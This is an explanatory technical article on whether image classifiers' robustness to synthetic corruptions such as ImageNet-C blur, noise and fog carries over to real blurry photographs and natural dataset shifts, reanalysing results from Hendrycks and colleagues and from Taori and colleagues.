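# Does robustness to synthetic image corruptions carry over to real ones? The evidence on blur and other corruptions

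## Synthetic corruptions, real corruptions and ways to measure transfer

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list. Researchers often train and compare classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs in 1,000 classes. Everyday photographs can be much worse than the typical ImageNet picture because of camera shake, missed focus, fog, or sensor noise in low light. Corruption robustness is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy on such pictures.

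Degraded photographs with reliable labels are expensive to collect, so most researchers use software to add degradations, called synthetic corruptions, to clean, labelled photographs. The original labels still apply, since a blurred photograph of a lighthouse still shows a lighthouse. Real corruptions arise during exposure, in the camera or in front of it. Robustness transfers if it carries over from synthetic corruptions to real ones, and the evidence on whether it does looks contradictory.

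In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) called robustness to synthetic blur "highly predictive" of robustness to real blur, citing *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020). But they also cited *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) for the finding that robustness to the usual synthetic corruptions has no correlation with robustness to "natural corruptions". They concluded that nobody really knew when synthetic corruptions could stand in for natural ones.

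The summary is slightly overstated. Taori and colleagues reported a weak positive correlation (r = 0.24, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one), and they left open whether particular synthetic corruptions might be better predictors than the average over many. The findings still conflict, and how seriously depends on what each group tested and how it scored the results.

### The construction of ImageNet-C

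Much of the argument concerns one benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at 5 severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the set. The types fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
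- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The code shows how literally each synthetic corruption imitates its real counterpart. The settings in the table come from an adapted copy of that code in the software package yamle, and apply to images more than 64 pixels wide. The copy has a rewritten motion blur routine, which the snow routine also uses, so the rows for motion blur and snow may differ in detail from the original. Most of the blurs replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and the pattern of weights (the kernel) determines the kind of blur.

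| Corruption | What it imitates | What the code does | Mildest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | A lens out of focus | Averages over a disc with a softened edge | Radius 3 to 10 pixels |
| Frosted glass blur | A frosted pane | Blurs lightly, swaps pixels with random near neighbours, blurs again | Swaps across at most 1 to 4 pixels |
| Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | Averages along a straight line at a random angle | Spread of the weights 3 to 15 pixels |
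| Zoom blur | A camera rushing at an object | Averages the image with enlarged copies of itself | Largest copy about 10% to 30% bigger |
| Gaussian noise | Low light | Adds an independent random number to every colour value | Standard deviation 0.08 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Fog | Fog | Adds a random cloud pattern, then rescales the result | Cloud strength 1.5 to 3 |
| Snow | Falling snow | Whitens the photograph and lays streaked specks over it | Weight of the unwhitened photograph 0.8 to 0.55 |
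| Frost | Ice on a lens or window | Adds a random crop from a stored picture of frost | Weight of the frost 0.4 to 0.75 |
| Brightness | Strong daylight | Raises the brightness value of every pixel | 0.1 to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Fog takes the most steps. The code first makes a cloud with the diamond-square algorithm. It starts from a coarse grid of points, gives each midpoint the average of its neighbours plus a random amount, then halves the spacing and repeats with smaller random amounts until every pixel has a value. After scaling this cloud F to run from 0 to 1, it combines the cloud with the photograph x:

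$$x_{\text{foggy}} = (x + cF)\,\frac{m}{m + c}$$

Here c is the cloud strength and m is the brightest value in the photograph. If m is 1, the photograph keeps 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, of its original contrast at the mildest severity and 25% at the strongest. The formula doesn't include distance, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more than nearby ones.

For snow, the code generates a field of random numbers, enlarges it, deletes everything below a threshold and smears the remaining specks in one direction. It adds this layer twice, the second time upside down. It does not account for each flake's distance from the camera. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) makes the same criticism of motion blur, giving a picture with identical motion blur at every distance from the camera as an example of a corruption unlikely to occur in the real world.

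Other simplifications are easier to miss. The brightness corruption only brightens images, so it doesn't represent dim conditions such as dusk. Gaussian noise is equally strong in shadows and highlights before the code clips values outside the permitted range. The separate shot-noise corruption varies with the light, as noise from the random arrival of light does in a camera. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every corruption includes some compression as well. These simplifications don't prove that the benchmark is misleading, because a crude imitation of fog could still confuse classifiers in much the same way as real fog. Only a comparison with real images can settle whether it does.

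Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the benchmark only for testing. They discouraged training on its 15 corruption types, because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is, and supplied four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for development. Researchers still use the benchmark. *SwordBench* (2026) counts 19 corruptions, including the extras, and leaves severity 5 out of its experiments on the grounds that it alters the images too drastically.

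### Corruption error

To score a classifier f on corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich measure its error rate E (the share of images for which its single best guess is wrong) at each severity s. They add up the five rates and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. The quotient is the corruption error, CE. Its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, mCE:

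$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the harder corruptions from dominating the average. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard network in this literature, has an mCE of 76.7%. Its corruption error is 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted glass blur, where it makes nearly as many mistakes as AlexNet.

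Part of that improvement has nothing to do with corruption, since ResNet-50 also makes far fewer mistakes on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error rate before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

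On this measure ResNet-50 averages 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet, because it starts from a higher accuracy and loses more of it when images are corrupted. When clean performance counts toward the score, ResNet-50 is about a quarter better than AlexNet.

The mCE also weights all 15 corruption types equally, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of corruption robustness weights corruptions by their approximate frequency in the world. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) object to equal weighting because natural phenomena differ widely in how often they occur and how much harm they do. According to *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), research groups have also used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, so small differences between scores in different papers may mean little.

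### Real corruption and natural dataset shift

"Natural" has two meanings here. Hendrycks and colleagues meant real corruptions, such as snow, fog, blur and low-light noise. Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if researchers modified existing images to test robustness. Under their definition, unedited photographs of a foggy street and of a chair lying on its side in sharp focus both count as natural.

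Most of the tests involved natural dataset shifts, which are differences between collections of unmodified photographs and need not involve any corruption. ImageNetV2 is a second test set, collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. ObjectNet shows objects at random rotations, against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints. Classifiers do worse on both than on the original test images, but blur, noise and weather are not the distinguishing features of either collection.

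Laugros and colleagues used the word "corruption" even more loosely. Their "natural corruptions" include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A (photographs that ResNet-50 models had misclassified), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions such as paintings and embroidery) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), although a drawing of a dog isn't really a corrupted photograph. When they compared the blur result with the zero-correlation result, they were therefore comparing a finding about real corruption with a finding about dataset shift. The two findings are compatible, because a filter that imitates defocus may predict performance on out-of-focus photographs without predicting performance on photographs of chairs on their sides. The blur result is also weaker evidence against Taori and colleagues than Hendrycks and colleagues suggested, because nobody had assembled the natural test sets in the Taori study for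 their blur.

Drenkow and colleagues define a corruption as a rare sample from an unchanged distribution, and a distribution shift as a change in the distribution itself. In their example of a car that reads street signs, snow in the region where its makers collected the training images is a corruption, even if it falls only once in ten years. Driving the car to a country with different signs and a different script is a shift. They also sort corruptions by origin: the environment (weather, lighting), the sensor (noise, blur) or later processing (compression). JPEG artefacts are hard to classify as synthetic or real, because software also produces them in everyday use.

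Real test sets rarely separate the effects of corruption from those of dataset shift. People who post blurry pictures may photograph different subjects from those in ImageNet, or frame them differently. A fall in accuracy from ImageNet to a set of real blurry photographs can therefore reflect both the blur and other differences between the collections. Photographing the same scene with and without the corruption avoids most of these other differences, but it takes far more work than searching a website for corrupted images.

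### Three meanings of transfer

Even with the test images settled, researchers use "transfer" for at least three things.

One way to measure transfer is to check whether synthetic scores rank models in roughly the same order as real scores. This matters to a team that has twenty classifiers but no foggy photographs and wants to choose the model that does best on synthetic fog. The usual statistic is the Pearson correlation across models, which depends heavily on which models are included. A mixture of very weak and very strong classifiers will produce a high correlation between almost any two tests, because the strong ones do better on both.

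An engineer with a single model instead needs to know whether a change that helps on synthetic images also helps on real ones. This means comparing the model before and after an intervention, such as more training data or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Hendrycks and colleagues' blur result is mostly of this type, since every intervention that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on their real blurry photographs. Laugros and colleagues' phrase "highly predictive" makes it sound more like a result about ranking.

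The third meaning concerns training on synthetic corruptions, such as training a network on artificial fog and then testing it on real fog. ImageNet-C scores provide little evidence about this kind of transfer, because the protocol discourages training on the benchmark's own corruptions. The network may learn to handle the artificial filter without learning to handle real fog. An early reason for concern came from 2016 work by Vasiljevic and colleagues, cited by Hendrycks and Dietterich, in which training on one type of blur was not enough to cope with other types.

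The answers to these questions can differ. Taori and colleagues found that scores on a few individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked performance under dataset shifts better than most, but training on those corruptions did not make models substantially more robust to the shifts.

### Accuracy drop, effective robustness and relative robustness

All three kinds of comparison need a measure of robustness, but the obvious measures can rank the same models differently. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Model A classifies 80% of clean images and 75% of shifted images correctly, while model B classifies 90% and 76% correctly. B is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points from clean to shifted images and A's drops only 5, so A seems more robust. Clean accuracy is a confounder because B's score on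 the shifted images is partly due to B being a better classifier in general.

The simplest correction is the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus shifted accuracy. Laugros and colleagues call it residual robustness, although lower values are better, and use it because industry usually measures robustness this way. They say it allows a fair comparison only between models of similar clean accuracy, and that their own models meet this condition. That seems doubtful, because their models range from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101, and Hendrycks and Dietterich measured clean error rates of 30.2% and 21.0% for networks of those two families.

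The condition matters because using the drop to measure robustness assumes that each extra point of clean accuracy brings exactly one extra point on the shifted images, which is often false. Taori and colleagues found that each point of ImageNet accuracy above ResNet-50's level came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The drop there therefore shrinks as models improve, even if nobody has tried to make them more robust.

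Effective robustness replaces the assumption with a measured trend. Taori and colleagues took 78 standard models, trained without any robustness intervention, and plotted shifted accuracy against clean accuracy on a logit scale, which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. A straight line through these points gives the baseline β, the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with a given clean accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that baseline:

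$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the clean images and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted ones. For the two imaginary models, A's effective robustness minus B's comes to β(0.90) − β(0.80) − 0.01. Model A is therefore the more robust whenever ordinary models gain more than one point on the shifted images as their clean accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. If the baseline were flat, B would win after all. The verdict depends on the trend, which differs from one test set to another, and Taori and colleagues concede that on other shifts it may also depend on things like a model's architecture.

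High effective robustness is no use by itself, since an intervention can raise it while making a model worse on everything. Suppose somebody had produced model A by applying some robustness method to model B. Its effective robustness would normally have gone up, and yet it would now mislabel more of the shifted images and twice as many of the clean ones. To catch such cases Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, the plain change in shifted accuracy from the original model f to the altered model f′:

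$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

In the example τ is −1 point. They count an intervention as useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

The two sides of the dispute measured transfer differently. Hendrycks and colleagues compared error rates on the blurry photographs without correcting for clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues correlated effective robustness on synthetic corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A set of models that improve steadily on both clean and degraded images could show strong transfer by the first method and none by the second.

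## Ten classifiers on a thousand real blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues read Taori and colleagues as suggesting that ImageNet-C's corruptions had little to do with robustness in the real world. To test this for blur, they searched the photo-sharing website Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes followed by the word "blurry", and collected 1,000 photographs with real blur from 100 classes. They called the set Real Blurry Images.

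They ran ten classifiers on these photographs and on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom) to see whether changes that helped on one also helped on the other.

### The ten classifiers

The baseline is a plain ResNet-50, trained on the usual 1.3 million ImageNet images. The tenth classifier is ResNet-152, a larger network of the same family with 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 25.5 million. The other eight are ResNet-50s with some change to the training or the network:

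- Pretraining: the network first learns from ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million labelled images in about 21,000 classes.
- Self-attention: extra layers (a design called CBAM) help the network relate distant parts of an image.
- Adversarial training: the network trains on images with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. No colour value moves by more than 4/255 of its range.
- Speckle noise: software multiplies each pixel of the training images by 1 plus a random number.
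- Style transfer: a second network repaints training photographs in the styles of artworks.
- AugMix, DeepAugment, and the two together.

None of the ten classifiers was trained on ImageNet-C's blurs. The best result in the study came from combining AugMix and DeepAugment.

### How AugMix and DeepAugment alter the training images

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) presents a data augmentation method that addresses a known problem: networks tend to memorise the particular distortions in their training images and fail on others. More varied distortions should help, but applying many random operations in sequence soon makes an image unrecognisable. AugMix instead applies short chains of operations and averages the resulting images.

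For each training image x, the software builds three chains. Each chain applies one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of colour levels, and the strength of each operation is also random. The software then averages the three results C₁(x), C₂(x) and C₃(x) with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, and mixes this average with the original:

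$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,C_i(x)$$

The number m is random too, between 0 and 1. Mixing the original back in keeps the object recognisable.

The second half of the method is a change to the training objective. The software makes two different AugMix versions of each image, and the network produces three sets of class probabilities: p₀ for the original, p₁ and p₂ for the altered versions. Training then minimises

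$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2), \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{3}(p_0+p_1+p_2)$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for missing the correct label y, applied only to the original image. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so JS is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for all three images and grows as they diverge. The constant λ sets the weight of the JS term.

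Both the mixing and the consistency term reduce errors. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues measured their effects separately on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to much smaller images. A standard network mislabelled 26.9% of the corrupted images. Training on a single random chain per image reduced this to 17.0%, mixing several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term to the mixing reduced it to 11.2%.

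AugMix leaves out every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including contrast and brightness changes, and uses no blurring or noise. But it may still give a network some indirect training on blur, because averaging a photograph with shifted copies of itself produces ghosted edges rather like those of a shaken camera. ImageNet-C's zoom blur is also an average of displaced copies.

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in the same study as the blurry photographs, distorts each training image by passing it through a neural network that normally returns a similar image. They used two such networks, one built for image compression and one for increasing resolution. As the image passes through, the software randomly damages the network by setting some of its weights to zero, flipping their signs, transposing them or applying similar operations to the signals between layers.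 The output usually still shows the same object, but with strange colours and textures. Each network produces one distorted copy of the whole training set, and the classifier trains on both copies together with the clean images.

The damage matters more than the choice of network, as Hendrycks and colleagues found in the supplement that a variant with untrained, randomly generated networks also worked. They describe the augmentations as disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions, but one of the random operations is convolution, the kind of weighted averaging that produces a blur. They did not measure how often the output was blurry.

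### Error rates on synthetic and real blur

The table gives the share of images that each classifier mislabelled, in per cent. The column for synthetic blur averages the four blur types.

| Classifier | Clean images | Synthetic blur | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-50 (baseline) | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
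| Style transfer | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| Self-attention | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| Pretraining | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |

Eight of the nine alternatives made fewer mistakes than the baseline on both synthetic and real blur. The ninth, adversarial training, made more on both. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C can track robustness to real corruptions, and in their 2020 preprint they called it "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness".

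They reported no correlation coefficient, so the correlations and differences here are calculated from their published tables. Across all ten classifiers, performance on synthetic blur and performance on real blur have a correlation of 0.87. Without the adversarially trained network, the correlation rises to 0.94, because that network did far worse on the real photographs than the trend among the other nine predicts. With the best classifier also removed, the correlation is 0.92, so the agreement doesn't depend on a single extreme case.

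The gains were much smaller on real photographs. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by 7 on real blur. Across the nine classifiers without adversarial training, each point of improvement on synthetic blur was associated with about a third of a point on real blur. A team that used ImageNet-C to choose among these classifiers would have chosen the best one for real blur too, but overestimated how much it would reduce error there.

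A thousand photographs also leave a good deal of sampling error. For an error rate p on n photographs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6 points. Pretraining, AugMix, ResNet-152 and DeepAugment all lie between 54.2% and 54.8%, a range of six photographs. Their order means nothing, although their synthetic scores differ by up to 5 points. The same is true of self-attention, style transfer and speckle noise, which are within four photographs of each other.

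The difference between two classifiers would have a standard error of about 2.2 points if each had been tested on its own random sample. They were all tested on the same photographs, which usually makes comparisons more precise, but the table gives only totals, so the added precision can't be calculated. The best classifier's 7-point gain is very unlikely to be chance, but the 1.8-point gain from speckle noise easily could be. All eight differences are gains, which is some evidence that they are real, but all are measured against the same ResNet-50. If it happened to do badly on these photographs, every alternative would look like an improvement.

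One row of the published table contains an error. ResNet-152's figures for the four blurs (67, 81, 66 and 74) average 72, but the printed average is 58. The four figures are identical to the network's corruption errors elsewhere in the paper, which are error rates divided by AlexNet's, while the other rows give plain error rates. Converting them back to plain error rates, with ResNet-50's two sets of figures as a guide, gives about 54, 66, 52 and 59. These average 58, so the printed average seems right. The same mismatch appears in the supplement and in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of the co-authors.

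### Better classifiers or more robust ones?

Hendrycks and colleagues compared raw error rates, so some of the ten classifiers may have done better on blurry photographs only because they were better at recognising things in general. This can't explain the best classifier's gain, because DeepAugment and AugMix together made the network slightly worse on clean images (24.2% errors against 23.9%).

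ResNet-152 is harder to judge. It made 2.2 points fewer errors than ResNet-50 on clean images and 4.4 points fewer on the blurry photographs. If robustness meant the drop in accuracy from clean to blurry images, only half of the 4.4-point gain would count as robustness. Perhaps none of it should, since an ordinary improvement in clean accuracy may well bring a larger improvement on harder images. Measuring effective robustness would settle this, but it requires a baseline from many ordinary classifiers, and only two of these ten (ResNet-50 and ResNet-152) are ordinary.

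Judging very roughly from those two, each point of clean error corresponds to two points of error on the blurry photographs. Pretraining and self-attention each lowered the clean error by 1.5 points, so each should have lowered the error on real blur by about 3 points without any special robustness. The actual reductions were 3.9 and 2.2 points. Given the sampling error, there is little reason to think either did more than make the network a better classifier. DeepAugment lowered the error on real blur by 4.5 points with almost no change on clean images, which looks more like robustness to blur.

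Clean error probably doesn't explain the agreement between synthetic and real blur. Over all ten classifiers, it correlates with error on real blur at 0.94, more strongly than error on synthetic blur does, but this is almost entirely due to the one network with adversarial training, which nearly doubled its clean error. Among the other nine, the correlation with error on real blur is 0.25 for clean error and 0.94 for error on synthetic blur. After subtracting each network's clean error from both blur errors, synthetic and real blur still correlate at 0.87 for all ten and 0.96 for the nine.

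As usual, the accuracy drop favors networks that had less accuracy to lose. By that measure, the adversarially trained network is the most robust of the ten on real blur, with a drop of 25.4 points against 27.5 for the network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, but it mislabels nearly three quarters of the photographs.

### Synthetic weather predicts real blur about as well

If ImageNet-C's blurs track real blur because they resemble it, its other corruptions should track real blur less well. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for all 15 corruptions in the same tables, so this can be checked. The next table shows how closely each group of corruptions correlates with the error on real blurry photographs. Each group's score is the simple average of its corruption errors, except for blur, which uses the error rates given earlier.

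| Synthetic corruptions | All ten classifiers | Without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Weather | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Digital | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Only noise does clearly worse, evidently because resistance to noise doesn't bring much resistance to blur. Training on speckle noise reduced the corruption errors for the three noise types by about 31 points on average, but it reduced the error on real blur by only 1.8 points.

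Synthetic weather and digital corruptions, however, predict real blur about as well as synthetic blur does. Artificial frost doesn't look like camera shake, so the likelier reason is that these interventions tend to help with many corruptions at once, and a classifier that copes with artificial snow also copes with synthetic and real blur. With nine or ten classifiers, small differences between these correlations aren't meaningful, and the study can't separate this explanation from the possibility that synthetic blur predicts real blur because the two look alike. Separating them would require classifiers that are good at synthetic blur and poor at synthetic weather, or the reverse, and none of the ten fit either description.

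The individual blurs offer a little evidence for resemblance. With the ResNet-152 figures corrected, motion blur correlates with real blur at 0.94 across the nine classifiers, defocus at 0.91, frosted glass at 0.88 and zoom at 0.83. Camera shake and missed focus are probably the most common causes of blur on Flickr, and few people take photographs through frosted glass or while zooming. The correlations fall in the expected order, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

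AugMix and DeepAugment also scored within two images of each other on the real photographs, despite quite different results on synthetic blur. AugMix reduced the error on motion blur by 15 points and on zoom blur by 13, as one might expect if averaging displaced copies indirectly trains a classifier to handle those two. DeepAugment's reductions were only 10 and 3 points. It did better on defocus and frosted glass, reducing the error by 13 points on each, compared with 9 and 8 for AugMix.

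### Why the real gain was smaller

Several things could explain why 20 points on synthetic blur became 7 on real blur, and the study's design makes it hard to tell them apart.

The most important limitation is that the blurry photographs have no sharp counterparts. ResNet-50's error rate is 34.8 points higher on them than on clean ImageNet images, but nobody knows how much of that comes from blur and how much from different subjects or framing. The clean error rates also cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the photographs cover only 100, which may be easier or harder than average. If much of the extra error has causes other than blur, even a classifier fully robust to blur would have improved less on these photographs than on ImageNet-C, where the blur filter is the only difference from the clean images.

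The blur itself may also differ. Hendrycks and colleagues did not sort the photographs by type or strength of blur. A search for "blurry" could return photographs blurred by camera shake, missed focus, fast-moving animals or deliberate effects, in unknown proportions. The results apply to pictures that people chose to post and describe as blurry, so the set would miss slightly soft photographs whose owners didn't notice the blur or think it worth mentioning. Those may be the blurry photographs that classifiers process most often in use.

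Wrong labels could also have shrunk every gain, since no classifier improves on an image whose recorded label is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues used paid workers and then graduate students to check the images in ImageNet-R, their set of artistic renditions. They describe no such check for the blurry photographs, although they do state that each one belongs to an ImageNet class. But wrong labels can't be the main reason for the small gains. About 65% of the labels would have to be wrong to turn a true gain of 20 points into 7, and ResNet-50 could then hardly have matched the recorded label on 41% of the photographs, as it did.

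### How far the result extends

Hendrycks and colleagues tested only one real corruption, blur, which is far too little evidence for their broader claim that ImageNet-C tracks real corruptions in general. They added that the result was to be expected because computer vision researchers had used synthetic corruptions as substitutes for decades, but this is a weak argument, since a long-standing practice can be mistaken. They do have good evidence that synthetic augmentation can help outside synthetic tests, because it helped on blurry photographs that no software had altered. However, the same methods did little for their storefront and clothing photographs, and they concluded that no single score can represent robustness.

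The study also provides no evidence about training on artificial blur, because none of the ten classifiers was trained directly on it. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) found that training on simulated camera shake partly carried over to defocus and subject motion.

All ten classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Hendrycks and colleagues also had ImageNet-C scores for four other networks but left them out of the blur comparison. One of the four had been pretrained on about a billion Instagram photographs, and it would have been a useful test because those photographs presumably included many blurry snapshots. Newer classifiers trained on huge collections of web images have probably seen many blurry photographs too, and may have learned to handle real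 blur from them. For these classifiers, the relation between synthetic and real scores could be stronger or weaker than it was for the ten.

Testing newer models would not be difficult, since the project's description, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, includes a download link for the photographs. However, a limited search found no re-run on newer models, and Basart's dissertation from December 2021 still has the original ten rows.

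## Two hundred classifiers on natural dataset shifts

Taori and colleagues tested far more classifiers than Hendrycks and colleagues did, but had no test set of real corruptions. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to find out whether methods that make a classifier more robust to synthetic changes also make it more robust to photographs from a new source.

Other groups had already released most of the models. Taori and colleagues count 78 standard models, 86 with some robustness intervention (such as adversarial training, data augmentation or an altered architecture) and 30 trained on far more data than usual, in some cases a billion Instagram pictures. These add up to 194 of the 204 models, and the paper has no explanation for the other ten.

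Most of the 213 conditions are synthetic corruptions at different severities. There are 20 types of corruption, 18 of them in two versions. One version uses the published ImageNet-C files, which have some JPEG compression. For the other, Taori and colleagues applied the corruption in memory. They treated the two versions separately because earlier work had found that the compression can noticeably affect accuracy.

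### What the seven natural tests change

ImageNetV2 was meant to differ from ImageNet only in its photographs, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of networks. Part of that drop may be an artefact. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues (2020) that it shrinks to 3.6 points after correcting for statistical bias in how the set was built.

ObjectNet contains images of objects with unusual rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints. Taori and colleagues used the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, and used accuracy on ImageNet images of those classes as the clean score.

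Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) introduced two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust (from YouTube), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* Human experts grouped frames that look nearly alike. Taori and colleagues used each set for two tests. In the anchor-frame test, a classifier labels one frame per group, which tests the shift from photographs to video stills. In the worst-frame test, it also labels up to 20 similar frames around the anchor, and a single mistake counts as a failure for the whole group. Shankar and colleagues had found median accuracy drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 points on YTBB-Robust.

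Video stills often contain motion blur and compression artifacts, so these sets probably come closest to real corruption. But the experts checked that the frames were not very blurry, which must have removed the blurriest examples.

ImageNet-A, the seventh test, contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Weaker networks score close to chance (0.5%) on it, so a network's score depends heavily on whether it is better than a ResNet-50.

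### Correlations with synthetic robustness

Taori and colleagues computed each model's effective robustness on every test, meaning its accuracy beyond what its clean accuracy predicts. They excluded the standard models, which they had used to set the baselines, and correlated the other models' synthetic and natural scores. The synthetic score was an average over either all corruptions or four adversarial attacks, in which software searches for a tiny change to the image that causes a mistake.

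| Natural test | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

These figures come from the appendix. In the main text, Taori and colleagues report 0.24 and −0.05 for ImageNetV2, the numbers that later papers discuss. A correlation of 0.24 means that corruption robustness accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. With roughly 120 models, the correlation's margin of error is about ±0.18, and probably larger because many of the models are closely related.

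Laugros and colleagues summarize the evidence as showing no correlation, which fits ObjectNet and ImageNet-A and nearly fits ImageNetV2. It doesn't fit the video tests, where the correlations with corruption robustness range from 0.50 to 0.65. Taori and colleagues describe the anchor-frame correlations as significant though not very strong, and leave the reason to future work.

The highest figure in the table, 0.84, is less impressive than it looks because adversarially trained networks have high effective robustness on the worst-frame tests (6.7 points on average for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 for YTBB-Robust) but start from much lower accuracy. Among the ResNet-50s, adversarial training lowered worst-frame accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust by 8.5 points on average, so an ordinary network would have been a better choice for stable labels on video.

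### Blur, noise, weather and brightness one at a time

Robustness to one corruption could predict robustness to natural shifts well even if the average over all corruptions does not, so Taori and colleagues also published a coefficient for each corruption. The next table shows the coefficients for the ImageNet-C files.

| Synthetic corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor | YTBB-Robust, anchor | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame |
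|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Motion blur | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Zoom blur | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Frosted glass blur | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Speckle noise | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Shot noise | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
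| Impulse noise | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.64 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The worst-frame results for YTBB-Robust follow the same pattern as those for ImageNet-Vid-Robust. On ImageNet-A, every coefficient in these rows is between 0 and 0.16.

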